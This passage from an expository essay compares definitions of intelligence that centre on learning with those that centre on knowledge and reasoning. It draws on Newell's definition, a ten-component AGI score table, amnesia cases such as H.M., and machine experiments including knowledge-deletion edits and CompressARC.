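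The definition also separates intelligence from performance. Suppose one doctor knows 1,000 facts relevant to her patients and uses 900 of them when they matter, while another knows 100 and uses them all. The second doctor is more intelligent in Newell's sense, though most patients would be better off with the first. If the first doctor learns another 100 facts that she never manages to apply, her share falls from 90 percent to about 82, so learning has made her less intelligent by this definition. The percentages are only an illustration, since Newell's kind of knowledge does not come in countable units, but the example shows how far his definition is from the learning view.

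John Laird, who built the AI system Soar with Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, defended the definition again in *Intelligence, Knowledge & Human-like Intelligence* (2020), a response to Wang. He separates how well an agent uses its knowledge from how much it knows. On his account, learning matters because it gives an agent more knowledge to use. Soar illustrates this separation. According to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022), all Soar agents have the same underlying architecture. Two agents can therefore differ greatly in what they know and still have the same machinery for using it.

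### A system with no knowledge to use

Under Newell's definition, a system that knows nothing counts as perfectly intelligent, but only vacuously. The principle of rationality requires an action only if the agent knows that the action will lead to a goal. An agent that knows nothing never meets this condition, so it can never violate the principle or fail to use knowledge it has.

For this reason, the machine in the disputed case would get a perfect score in the morning. A copy of it without its learning procedure would get the same score, and so would a broken robot whose goal is to reach the door but which knows nothing about how to do it. The score therefore doesn't support either side of the dispute.

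A defender of Newell could reply that the definition applies only to agents that have some knowledge, so the machine would have no score in the morning and would get one during its first lesson. This fits Newell's own doubt that it makes sense to attribute knowledge without rational behaviour, or rational behaviour without knowledge. But the reply may not remove the difficulty. Suppose the machine, once its engineers switch it on, starts to press keys and watch what happens. An observer could predict this by attributing to it the knowledge that trying things is a way to find out about them. Newell defines knowledge by its role in prediction, so a prior that produces sensible exploration might count as knowledge, although the machine did not acquire it.

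Another reply is to judge a system by how well it would use knowledge if it had some. This separates the machine from the broken robot, because the machine would soon apply whatever it read and the robot would not. Rosenbloom and colleagues come close to this reading when they judge Soar's architecture by how well it supports storing, retrieving, using and acquiring several kinds of knowledge. The machine could then be highly intelligent in the morning, provided it would use knowledge well once it had some, regardless of how fast it learned.

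Rosenbloom and colleagues treat what a system can learn as part of its *generality*, which includes the range of goals it can have and the range of knowledge it can acquire and use. They define intelligence separately, as how well a system applies its knowledge to the tasks within its range. The machine in the disputed case would have enormous generality from the start. But generality doesn't include how fast a system learns, so a system that took a century to learn medicine could have the same generality as one that took a day.

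### Fluid and crystallized ability

Psychologists arrived at a related division by studying differences between people. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell proposed that mental tests measure two broad abilities, and he later developed the theory with John Horn. *Fluid ability* is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the shape that completes a pattern of abstract figures. *Crystallized ability* is the capacity to use what education and experience have taught, and vocabulary tests are a common measure of it.

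The main evidence comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. Changes with age are further evidence, since scores on abstract-pattern tests tend to decline from early adulthood while vocabulary usually keeps growing for decades. An old person may therefore know far more than a young one but do worse on unfamiliar puzzles.

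Crystallized ability corresponds to knowledge better than fluid ability corresponds to learning. A person can solve a pattern puzzle using fluid ability and remember nothing about it a minute later. In Cattell's *investment theory*, people build up crystallized ability by applying their fluid ability to whatever they study. Fluid ability therefore helps to produce learning, along with time, interest and teaching, but is not learning itself.

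Later psychologists combined the work of Cattell and Horn with that of John Carroll, who had reanalysed hundreds of earlier studies, to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities below it and over 80 narrow ones at the bottom. Fluid reasoning, knowledge, and the long-term storage and retrieval of information are three separate broad abilities in this version.

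### Ten separate scores

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, adapted this theory to machines. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they leave out physical abilities and divide the remaining abilities into ten components, each worth 10 percent. A system that scores 100 percent counts as AGI.

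| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got 29 of 30 points on the three components that depend most on education, but none for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues test storage by, for example, asking for the name of someone met yesterday, or requesting a balance sheet formatted by a standard that came up earlier in the week. No healthy person could have this combination of scores, because people have to store what they learn to become educated. GPT-5 has it because training stored the knowledge in its weights before OpenAI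 froze them.

The test of on-the-spot reasoning uses problems that a system cannot solve by habit alone. GPT-5 received full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, and half marks for induction, which means finding the rule behind some examples. It received no marks for adaptation, the only part that resembles learning. In the adaptation test, the system sorts cards by an unstated rule, which it has to infer from being told whether each choice was right. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that current models would do better on adaptation.

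The reasoning score rose from 0 to 7 between the two models while the storage score stayed at 0, so a system can become much better at reasoning without any improvement in lasting memory. The comparison is less informative about how knowledge and reasoning are related, because both improved.

In the morning, the machine in the disputed case has no general knowledge, cannot read or do mathematics, and has nothing in memory to retrieve, so it would lose 40 points on these components alone. It would probably lose most of the other points too, because it couldn't understand the questions. If an examiner found a way to test its memory without language, it might get all 10 points for storage. But storage measures whether new information lasts, and is little guide to how much a system can do with it. A system that remembered every chess game it saw might get full marks for storage and never learn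 to play well.

The total therefore depends heavily on weighting the components equally, which Hendrycks and colleagues did to reward breadth. If storage counted for half and the other nine components shared the rest, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to about 32 percent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to a plain average because it lets great strength in one component make up for the complete absence of another. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores before taking a root, would instead give GPT-5 zero because its storage score is zero.

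*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism. Although the list of human abilities comes from outside AI research, so nobody can conveniently change it when a new model appears, the evaluator still has to choose the weights, how to combine scores, and the conditions under which a system may use memory. This last choice could decide the storage score by itself. If a product saves notes on past conversations, for example, its model might use them to recall a name from the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying abilities and distrust tasks that a system can solve by compensating for a missing one, so they would have some reason to refuse full credit for such notes.

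Later work has mostly reused the original scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* combines them differently, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reduces the ten components to two dimensions, neither of which includes vision or hearing. The figures therefore still describe models from 2023 and 2025, and are best read as an example of how uneven a system's abilities can be.

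### Reasoning as a third component

GPT-5's profile raises the question of whether a system that cannot store anything new could still be fully intelligent. *On the Definition of Intelligence* argues that it could. Under its definition, a system that is given examples of a concept does well if it produces examples that suitable judges can hardly tell from the given ones. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical language model that reliably answers a certain kind of problem, and whose weights are then fixed and all randomness removed from its answers. It regards this model as incapable of learning but still intelligent about those problems, because its answers are as good as before.

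This case is not clear-cut, because the model could still learn in context. To produce new examples from given ones, a system must also find out what the given ones have in common, which is close to learning. The argument works better if learning means a *lasting* change, which a frozen model cannot undergo.

The same paper distinguishes how well a system performs now, its *synchronic* capability, from how well it can move on to new concepts over time, its *diachronic* capability. It treats Chollet's measure as diachronic. In the morning, the machine in the disputed case has almost no synchronic capability and a great deal of diachronic capability. The distinction describes the case well, but synchronic capability still combines what the system knows with what it can work out from that knowledge.

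Reasoning, in this sense, means drawing conclusions from existing knowledge and the current input. Researchers can often measure it in machines by keeping a system's knowledge fixed and changing only how much it may reason. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) does this with the Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program's neural network can suggest a move immediately from what it learned in training. The full program also searches ahead, using the network to judge positions that might follow. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from differences in rating, the network alone reached 3,055 and the full program 5,185, a gap at which the stronger player should win practically every game. Both used the same weights, and the program learned nothing while it searched, so the improvement came from the search.

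Reasoning can also exist without knowledge. Stanford researchers removed the medical rules from MYCIN, kept the part that drew conclusions from them, and called the result EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN". It could not diagnose anything, but when other researchers gave it rules about lung disease, it became a program for interpreting breathing tests. Andrej Karpathy has proposed similarly removing most of the stored facts from language models while keeping their ability to think. EMYCIN had a reasoning procedure, almost no knowledge of the world and no way to learn, which shows that what remains after removing knowledge need not be learning capacity.

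The three components still affect one another, as Soar shows. When Soar has no rule that settles what to do next, it treats the choice as a new problem and reasons to an answer. It then saves a new rule that summarises this reasoning, which it can apply immediately next time. Rosenbloom and colleagues call this process *chunking*. The new rule makes Soar faster, but the answer already followed from what it knew. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, in *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (1986), distinguished improvements of this kind from learning something that does not follow from existing knowledge. On Newell's definition, chunking makes Soar more intelligent because it brings Soar closer to using everything it knows, whereas learning an unrelated fact from outside would only give it more knowledge to use.

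Rosenbloom and colleagues found that Soar dealt adequately with knowledge of how to act, but that serious questions remained about how it could store facts and past events. They traced the problem to the decision to make Soar learn only by chunking. A system may therefore be good at turning its reasoning into skill and still struggle to remember something it is told.

The original description of the disputed case leaves open how the machine reasons. One version might make billions of tiny adjustments after each game, so that it chooses good moves immediately but cannot look ahead. Another might adjust very little and work out the consequences of the rules each time it plays. Both could play chess like a master after an hour. If the engineers then changed how knights move, the first machine would probably need more games before it played well again, while the second could reason from the new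 rule at once.

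## Hard cases: learning without knowledge and knowledge without learning

The machine in the disputed case is imaginary, so anyone who describes it can make it learn as fast as their argument requires, which is not possible with a newborn child or a patient with amnesia. These real cases also show that learning and knowledge are rarely found entirely without each other.

### Learning without knowledge

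A newborn can learn a great deal and knows very little, but it does not quite start from scratch. It may inherit some core knowledge, and it has already spent weeks listening in the womb. In a 1986 experiment by Anthony DeCasper and Melanie Spence, pregnant women read a story aloud every day for about six weeks before giving birth. Their babies could later choose between recordings by changing how they sucked on a teat, and they tended to choose the story they had heard before birth.

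The newborn scores highly under Chollet's definition if the scope is human tasks, because a child can hold a conversation after hearing tens of millions of words, far fewer than a language model trains on. The child's inherited priors would lower the score, though nobody knows by how much. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, the score depends on how quickly rewards lose value over time, because a baby achieves almost nothing by its own efforts in its first weeks and a great deal in later decades. Under Newell's definition, all that matters is how well the baby uses what it knows. If it knows that crying brings milk, and cries when it is hungry, it does about as well as it can, because it has little other knowledge to use.

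Natural selection also began with no acquired knowledge, and it has produced eyes and wings. "Evolution is cleverer than you are" was a saying of the biochemist Leslie Orgel. The comparison with learning has some mathematics behind it. If a population contains several types that breed true, the share of each type changes in every generation like this:

new share = old share × average offspring of this type / average offspring of the whole population

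Natural selection changes the shares of types in a population by the same formula that Bayes' rule uses to revise probabilities when evidence arrives, though the match is exact only without mutation and interbreeding. Each type's share corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis, and its number of offspring corresponds to how probable the evidence is under that hypothesis. Suppose half the moths in a wood are dark, and dark moths leave three offspring for every one that pale moths leave. The dark share rises to 75 percent after one generation and 90 percent after two. Someone who started with even odds between two hypotheses, and twice saw evidence that was three times as probable under the first, would raise the first hypothesis's probability to the same 75 and then 90 percent. The moth population comes to carry information about the colour of the bark, although no moth has learned anything.

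Natural selection scores very low on Chollet's definition because it needed billions of years of trials. To apply Legg and Hutter's measure, an evaluator would have to treat a line of descent as an agent and offspring as its reward. Such an agent could exploit patterns that last for many generations, but it would do badly wherever early mistakes are fatal. Natural selection can't be scored on Newell's definition because it has no goals.

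Most people would probably agree with Newell here. This is a difficulty for the view that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to learn, since natural selection seems to have that capacity. The difficulty is smaller for Chollet's version of the view, under which natural selection can count as an extremely poor learner.

AIXI is the opposite case, an ideal learner whose prior contains little about any particular task. Chollet's formula would rate it very highly for that reason, and it has the highest possible score under Legg and Hutter's measure even in its first second. It is also perfect by Newell's definition, if its prior counts as knowledge, because its first action is the best one given what it expects. But if AIXI were switched off after that second, an observer could not have told its one action from a random one.

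A defender of the learning view can reply that an ability can exist without being used, just as sugar is soluble even if it never gets wet. The knowledge view relies on the same reasoning, because a surgeon is still skilled while she is asleep. But she only has to wake up before she can operate, while AIXI would first have to observe a great deal. The two views therefore disagree about how much preparation a system can still need and already count as having an ability.

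### Block's machine

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block thought that the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

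Nobody could build this machine. If the judge could choose from 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 10^90 conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because he was disputing the claim that a capacity to give sensible replies is enough for intelligence.

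The machine even appears to learn, although none of its entries change. If the judge says her dog is named Max and asks for the name ten minutes later, the machine answers correctly because it looks up the reply listed for the whole conversation so far.

Block's machine scores zero under Chollet's formula because it starts with the complete solution and has nothing left to generalize. It scores low under Legg and Hutter's measure because an hour of conversation is a tiny part of what they count. It does best under Newell's definition. An observer who predicts its replies by assuming that it knows where Paris is has to credit it with that knowledge, and for an hour it seems to use everything it knows. The machine could also qualify under *On the Definition of Intelligence*, which allows that a system that relies on memorization can be intelligent if its outputs fit the concept.

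Block would have taken these generous verdicts as refutations. A toy calculation in Djordjevic's *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) suggests a less drastic response, which is to test systems outside the stored cases. His agents see two bits, only one of which indicates the right action. One agent learns the rule and another memorizes all four combinations, so both are always right in training. When Djordjevic varied the number of irrelevant bits across 1,000 environments, the rule learner scored 1.00 for breadth of success and the memorizer scored 0.54. Block's machine would similarly have no stored replies to give once the hour was over.

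### H.M. and children with early amnesia

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on H.M., a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. He removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The operation reduced the seizures but left H.M. unable to remember new events. In *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, Scoville and Milner (1957) reported an IQ of 104 shortly before the operation and 112 about twenty months after it. His memory quotient after surgery was 67, on a scale where 100 is average. They give no memory quotient from before the operation.

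H.M.'s IQ may have been higher after the operation only because he was less drowsy, as Scoville and Milner suggest. They found no loss of reasoning or abstract thought. Yet in April 1955 he gave the date as March 1953, and he had no memory of a conversation that had ended just before the examination. He scored zero on hard word pairs and did not improve with repetition. H.M. and similar patients could keep a three-figure number in mind for several minutes if nobody distracted them. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* reports that H.M.'s IQ was still 112 when he was over 70, though IQ tests compare people with others of the same age and partly measure knowledge that he had acquired before the surgery.

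H.M. could still learn some things. Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day the task seemed new to him (Stanley and Krakauer, 2013, *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*). Facts were much harder for him to learn. In an experiment described in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020), healthy people needed 7.3 trials on average to learn eight rare words. H.M. had learned none of them after 20 trials, and the experimenters estimated that he would need 335. In a later study, however, he recognized some people who had become famous after his operation and knew a little about them.

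What amnesic patients can learn also depends on what they already know. In a game that Duff and colleagues describe, four patients had to tell a friend or spouse how to arrange cards with abstract figures. They invented names for the figures, such as "siesta man", and over repeated rounds their directions became quicker and shorter at the same rate as healthy people's. When the partner invented the names, patients learned little. The names they invented drew on associations they already had, whereas their partner's seemed arbitrary to them.

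Newell's definition fits H.M.'s test scores best, because he could still reason with what he knew. By Chollet's definition, he did badly at any task that required him to remember something after a distraction. He would have needed about 46 times as much practice as other people to learn the rare words, although he could presumably still solve a puzzle whose examples stayed in front of him. Legg and Hutter's measure gives him a lower score than before the operation, because he lost rewards wherever success depended on remembering something from an hour earlier.

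Children with similar injuries make it harder to treat H.M. as a case of knowledge without learning. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with damage to both hippocampi, one injured at birth and the others at four and nine. The three patients' hippocampi had 43 to 61 percent of normal volume, according to Duff and colleagues. They could not reliably remember everyday events, but they attended mainstream schools and acquired language and factual knowledge in the low-average to average range. The child injured at birth must have learned all of this after the injury.

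Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, report the same pattern in a larger group. Their 18 patients with developmental amnesia had a mean IQ of 95 but a mean memory quotient of 61, compared with a memory quotient of 108 for similar people without the condition. One patient, Jon, had learned how his journeys to the laboratory usually went but did not remember an unusual one he had just made. He had climbed 171 steps out of an underground station because the lift was broken, but when he reached the laboratory he said he had taken the lift, since he always did.

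Duff and colleagues doubt that these patients learn facts normally. The patients encounter a fact many times outside the laboratory, and they learn more slowly than other people under controlled conditions. In *Slowly learned but not forgotten*, Pauly‐Takacs and Moulin (2025) taught twelve abbreviations to CJ, a 15-year-old with amnesia after treatment for brain tumours, and to his 11-year-old sister. CJ needed far more repetition, but five years later he recalled nine of the twelve and she recalled three. This is one pair of siblings, and CJ could have come across abbreviations like VAT in the meantime. Still, his sister would have done better on a test after one lesson, while CJ did better after five years.

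H.M. therefore lost one important way of learning almost completely but kept others. His case shows that someone can reason well without being able to form new memories of events, but it does not show what intelligence would be like without any learning.

### The frozen language model

A frozen model comes closer to having knowledge without learning, at least if it does no in-context learning and answers each question separately, without using examples or earlier remarks. Chollet would call such a model a skill program and score its intelligence at zero. It would do poorly on Legg and Hutter's measure, like the knower in the two worlds. Newell would judge it by how much of its knowledge it used.

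In-context learning lets the model correct its next answer after a wrong one without any change to its weights, so it can score above zero on Chollet's definition and higher than before on Legg and Hutter's. It then resembles H.M. in conversation, with two differences. H.M. lost what he had just heard when the subject changed, but the model can still use what it has read as long as the text remains in its input. H.M. also got better at tracing the star from one day to the next, while a frozen model without saved notes doesn't improve at anything from one conversation to the next.

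Nobody has calculated scores for any of these cases, so the table gives only what each definition implies.

| Case | Chollet | Legg and Hutter | Newell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn child | High on human tasks, with a deduction for inherited priors | High if later rewards count for much | Nearly perfect, with very little knowledge |
| Natural selection | Very low | Low, if a line of descent counts as an agent | No score, because it has no goals |
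| AIXI in its first second | Very high | Highest possible | Perfect, if its prior counts as knowledge |
| Block's machine | Zero | Low | Nearly perfect for an hour |
| H.M. after surgery | Low for anything that must last | Lower than before surgery | About the same as before surgery |
| Frozen model, no in-context learning | Zero | Low | Depends on how fully it uses its knowledge |
| Frozen model with in-context learning | Above zero, by an unknown amount | Higher | Depends on the same thing, with more knowledge to use |

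Newell's definition is closest to ordinary opinion about H.M. but furthest from it about Block's machine. Legg and Hutter's definition gives fewer surprising results, but only because it counts both fast learning and broad competence as ways of earning reward.

### How much people differ in learning rate

Injury can slow learning enormously. Differences in learning speed among healthy people are harder to measure, and they may be smaller than school results suggest. As early as 1946, Woodrow found that gains from practice had little to do with intelligence-test scores or with gains on other tasks.

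Part of Woodrow's result may come from the arithmetic of gains. A gain is the difference between two test scores, and both contain some error. Call a test's reliability r, meaning the share of the differences between people that is not error, and let c be the correlation between the first and second scores. If scores are equally reliable and equally spread out both times, the reliability of the gain is

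(r − c) / (1 − c)

With r = 0.9 and c = 0.8, both respectable figures for a mental test, the result is 0.5, so half of the variation in gains would be error. Even if a single learning ability underlay two tasks, the gains on them could not correlate above 0.5. Weak correlations like Woodrow's are therefore compatible with a general ability to learn, but they do not support one.

In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023), Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues analysed 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 students using practice software in mathematics, science and language courses, from elementary school to college. The software broke each subject into small skills and gave help after mistakes. The researchers used a statistical model, rather than single before-and-after differences, to estimate how often each student was right before practising and how much each practice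 opportunity helped.

Students in the lower half began at about 55 percent correct and those in the upper half at about 75 percent, although all had been offered the same lectures and readings. Both groups learned at nearly the same rate, about 0.1 log-odds per opportunity. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong.) At that rate, a student who starts at 55 percent needs about twelve opportunities to reach 80 percent, and one who starts at 75 percent needs about three. A teacher who saw only how long each took might easily conclude that the second student learns four times as fast.

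The choice of scale affects this result. A gain of 0.1 log-odds equals about 2.5 percentage points at 55 percent and 1.9 at 75 percent, so in percentage points the weaker students learned slightly faster. The study also measured learning per practice opportunity, not per minute, so taking longer over each question did not lower a student's rate. Prompt, specific help may have evened out differences that would appear if students had to find their own mistakes.

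A more basic limit is that the practice data do not explain the 20-point gap in starting scores. Some students may have learned more from the lectures, in which case learning rates did differ, but earlier and under other conditions. Colvin, who in 1921 inferred capacity from what pupils in the same school had learned, could cite the gap as evidence for his view. Others could attribute it to previous courses or help at home. Even so, the data make it risky to infer how fast people learn from how much they know.

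### Ryle's argument that knowing includes learning

The definitions and studies above treat learning as something that comes before competent performance. Ryle thought it was also part of the performance. In *The Concept of Mind* he contrasts intelligent practice with habit, in which each performance is a copy of the last. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests his footholds and watches for trouble, and if he slips, he is unlikely to slip in the same way again. Each step depends on how the previous ones went, so, in Ryle's words, "the agent is still learning".

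If Ryle is right, a system that has stopped learning altogether has only habits, however good its results. This is plausible for a pocket calculator. It counts less against H.M. or a frozen model with in-context learning, because both can adjust what they do while they are doing it. Ryle's example shows that intelligent action requires this kind of adjustment, but not that anything has to remain afterwards, since the mountaineer would still have climbed intelligently if he forgot the whole climb the next morning.

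Stanley and Krakauer reach a related conclusion, though they reject Ryle's view that knowing how differs from knowing facts. They hold that a skilled person keeps acquiring facts about an activity and applies them better and better. H.M.'s hand became more precise, which they call *motor acuity*, but they deny that he acquired a skill. Because he did not remember the task, someone had to tell him again each day what to do.

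There is some evidence that old knowledge needs upkeep, at least in brains. Duff and colleagues report that patients with amnesia listed about half as many features of common words, such as "shirt", as other people did, even though they had known these words since long before their injuries. Earlier researchers had thought such patients' old knowledge was intact because they passed easier vocabulary tests. A network's stored weights do not fade like this, but they can become outdated, as H.M.'s knowledge of the date did, and a model that never learns will become less competent as the world changes.

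Learning without knowledge is also difficult to isolate. Learning well takes skill in noticing mistakes and choosing something sensible to try next. The machine in the disputed case therefore has at least one competence in the morning, the ability to learn. A defender of the knowledge view can grant this and still point out that the machine cannot yet do anything else.

### Whether "intelligence" names several properties

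One response to these cases is to stop looking for a single verdict. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many kinds of goal and environment, and they argue that any way of weighing them against each other is arbitrary. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give it a very different score.

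They call AI "strange" because its strengths and weaknesses do not follow the human pattern. An image classifier may outperform people on thousands of pictures and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. On their view, this mistake alone does not show that the classifier is unintelligent, just as falling for optical illusions does not show that people are unintelligent.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw on Cattell's two abilities, linking success at tasks with crystallized intelligence and adaptability with fluid intelligence. They say that neither can be straightforwardly weighed against the other. The case of H.M. shows that these two dimensions are not enough and that lasting learning needs a separate one. He kept his old knowledge and did well on tests of reasoning, so he had plenty of both kinds of intelligence, but he could not learn new words.

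Djordjevic also uses two scores instead of one. The first, *capability*, is how reliably a system achieves its goals across a chosen range of environments. The second, *efficiency*, is the useful information it gains divided by the energy it dissipates while learning. A trained system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency at that moment, which Djordjevic says is "not zero intelligence".

This handles the frozen model well but has trouble with the machine in the disputed case. Efficiency measures learning under way, and before its first lesson the machine has gained nothing, so it is no more efficient than the frozen model. To tell them apart, Djordjevic would have to count what a system *would* gain, as Chollet does. The energy figures in his toy example are also assumptions rather than measurements. He assigns the rule learner two bit erasures per episode and the memorizer three,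 and the rule learner's advantage in efficiency follows from that choice.

A critic may object that pluralism avoids the question, since a pluralist who is asked whether the machine is intelligent in the morning only lists its properties. The objection has some force against Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because their own definition is not neutral. They say that success at a task need not come on the first try, so a pluralist still has to say how long a system may take. If a day of study is acceptable, the machine can already practise medicine in their sense when its engineers switch it on, and the definition supports the learning view. If only a few minutes are acceptable, it supports the knowledge view.

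But a list is sometimes the right answer. In the nineteenth century, chemists found that people had been using the word "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and it would be a mistake to keep asking which one is really jade. The comparison holds only if the properties behind "intelligence" are distinct in the same way, and the evidence for that is uneven. H.M. and frozen models are strong evidence that lasting learning is separate from reasoning. They are weaker evidence that reasoning is separate from knowledge, because H.M. had both, and so does any language model that can answer a question.

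## Experiments that separate knowledge from reasoning in machines

H.M.'s case could not show whether reasoning survives the loss of knowledge, because the operation left most of his old knowledge in place. With a neural network, however, researchers can delete part of what it has learned and test what remains, or start from random weights and control everything it learns from then on.

### The cognitive core

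In Dwarkesh Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, said that *pretraining* does two unrelated things. Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text from the internet. It gives the model many facts, and it also gives the model procedures for solving problems and learning from its input, which Karpathy calls becoming intelligent. He thinks the facts probably hold models back, because models rely on them in situations that the internet does not cover. He wants researchers to remove much of the knowledge and keep the procedures, which he calls the *cognitive core*.

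Karpathy gave the example of a small chatbot program he had written with his own version of a standard component. The coding models he tried kept putting the standard one back.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz draws a different lesson from this example in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. In his view, the models were right to default to the standard version of that component, because almost nobody writes their own. Their fault was continuing to do so after being told otherwise, and a model with fewer facts might have the same fault. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can fully separate knowledge from intelligence. He expects that a version of himself who was equally smart in the abstract but knew far less "would effectively be kind of dumb". He accepts that a model with less knowledge costs less to run, but predicts that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong. Karpathy guesses that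 the core needs about a billion weights, which Mowshowitz considers too few for anything beyond simple tasks.

Karpathy wants a core that keeps skills but has its facts removed. This core would not be a learner from scratch, because its procedures would come from training and so count as acquired knowledge.

*A Technique of Pure Reason*, a forum essay that appeared a few weeks before Karpathy first wrote about the core, proposes a similar model that would get its facts from search tools or other models. According to the essay, nobody knows how to train a model to reason well without also training it to memorize, because every sentence of pretraining encourages both. A reader suggests supplying each training passage together with the facts needed to predict it, so that the model would gain nothing by memorizing them.

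### Deleting what a model has memorized

If Karpathy is right, researchers should be able to remove facts from a trained model without harming its reasoning. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, although they were trying to stop models from reciting their training text.

Merullo and colleagues' method depends on how sensitive a model is to small changes in its weights. The *curvature* in a direction is high if shifting the weights slightly in that direction quickly makes the model's predictions much worse. A direction that the model uses to recite a single poem matters a lot for that poem but hardly at all for anything else, so its curvature is low when averaged over a lot of text. A direction that the model uses for grammar matters a little for almost every sentence, so its average curvature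 stays high. They estimated these averages from about 20 million words and pieces of words, then removed the directions with the lowest curvature from three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model with seven billion weights whose training text is public.

To measure recitation, they gave the model 64 words or word pieces from its training text and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They chose passages that the original model recited almost perfectly. The edited model recited 3.4 percent of them. It also completed only 16.1 percent of a set of historical quotations that the original had known, although nobody had used those quotations to design the edit. Its scores on other tasks fell by very different amounts:

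| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The clearest comparison uses the same trivia questions in two ways. After the edit, the model's score fell from 78.0 to 64.8 percent when it had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0 to 72.0 percent when it could read the relevant Wikipedia page. The edit therefore damaged the model's store of facts more than its ability to find an answer in a text.

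The model's accuracy fell most on rare facts. It hardly changed for naming a country's largest city but fell by 78 percent for naming a company's chief executive. This makes sense if the model needs a separate direction for each rare fact but shares directions among common ones.

The damage to mathematics is harder to interpret. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model worked out 80 and 160 correctly, in the same words as the original, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It could still plan the solution but could no longer do the final sum. The original model may have memorized sums of this kind, in which case the edit removed stored facts, as intended. Or it may have had a precise mechanism for adding numbers that it used for little else, in which case the edit removed some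 reasoning along with the facts, which would support Mowshowitz. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

The high figures for logic also need careful interpretation. On a test of whether arguments are valid, the score fell from 54 to 52 percent after the edit. The model kept 96 percent of its original score, but guessing would get about half of the answers right, so it had little ability to lose. Two other tests give better evidence. The score went from 82.4 to 82.8 percent on a puzzle about who is lying, and from 76.4 to 81.2 percent on true-or-false expressions.

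Even so, the edited model is far from a cognitive core. It still answered most of the questions it could answer from memory before the edit, and it became worse at predicting ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues also expect that further training could bring back some of the memorized passages. In the trivia test, the researchers chose the right Wikipedia page, but a model with very little knowledge might be unable to choose it. This difficulty is close to Mowshowitz's reason for thinking that knowledge is part of thinking.

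### A network that learns from one puzzle

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) tried to do without knowledge rather than remove it from a trained model. Their system, CompressARC, starts each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with new random weights and trains only on that puzzle's few example pairs and the grid it has to transform.

The network has to reproduce all the visible grids from a short code. Training minimizes the number of bits in the code plus the number of bits needed to correct the network's mistakes. The missing grid can be anything, so the network fills it in with whatever pattern produced the others. Liao and Gu follow Occam's razor in assuming that the shortest description of the visible grids is the one most likely to be right about the missing grid.

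In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and each box's colour depends on whether it is at the top, bottom, left or right. After 50 training steps, the network's answer had the lines in place but nearly the same colour everywhere else. After 150 steps, neighbouring cells had similar colours, and after 350 most boxes had the right colour for their position. By 1,500 steps the answer was almost always correct. The code then contained little more than the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is roughly how a person would state the rule.

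CompressARC solved 20 percent of the 400 public evaluation puzzles with 2,000 steps per puzzle, which took about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. A standard image-processing network that also trained on only one puzzle at a time solved 0.75 percent.

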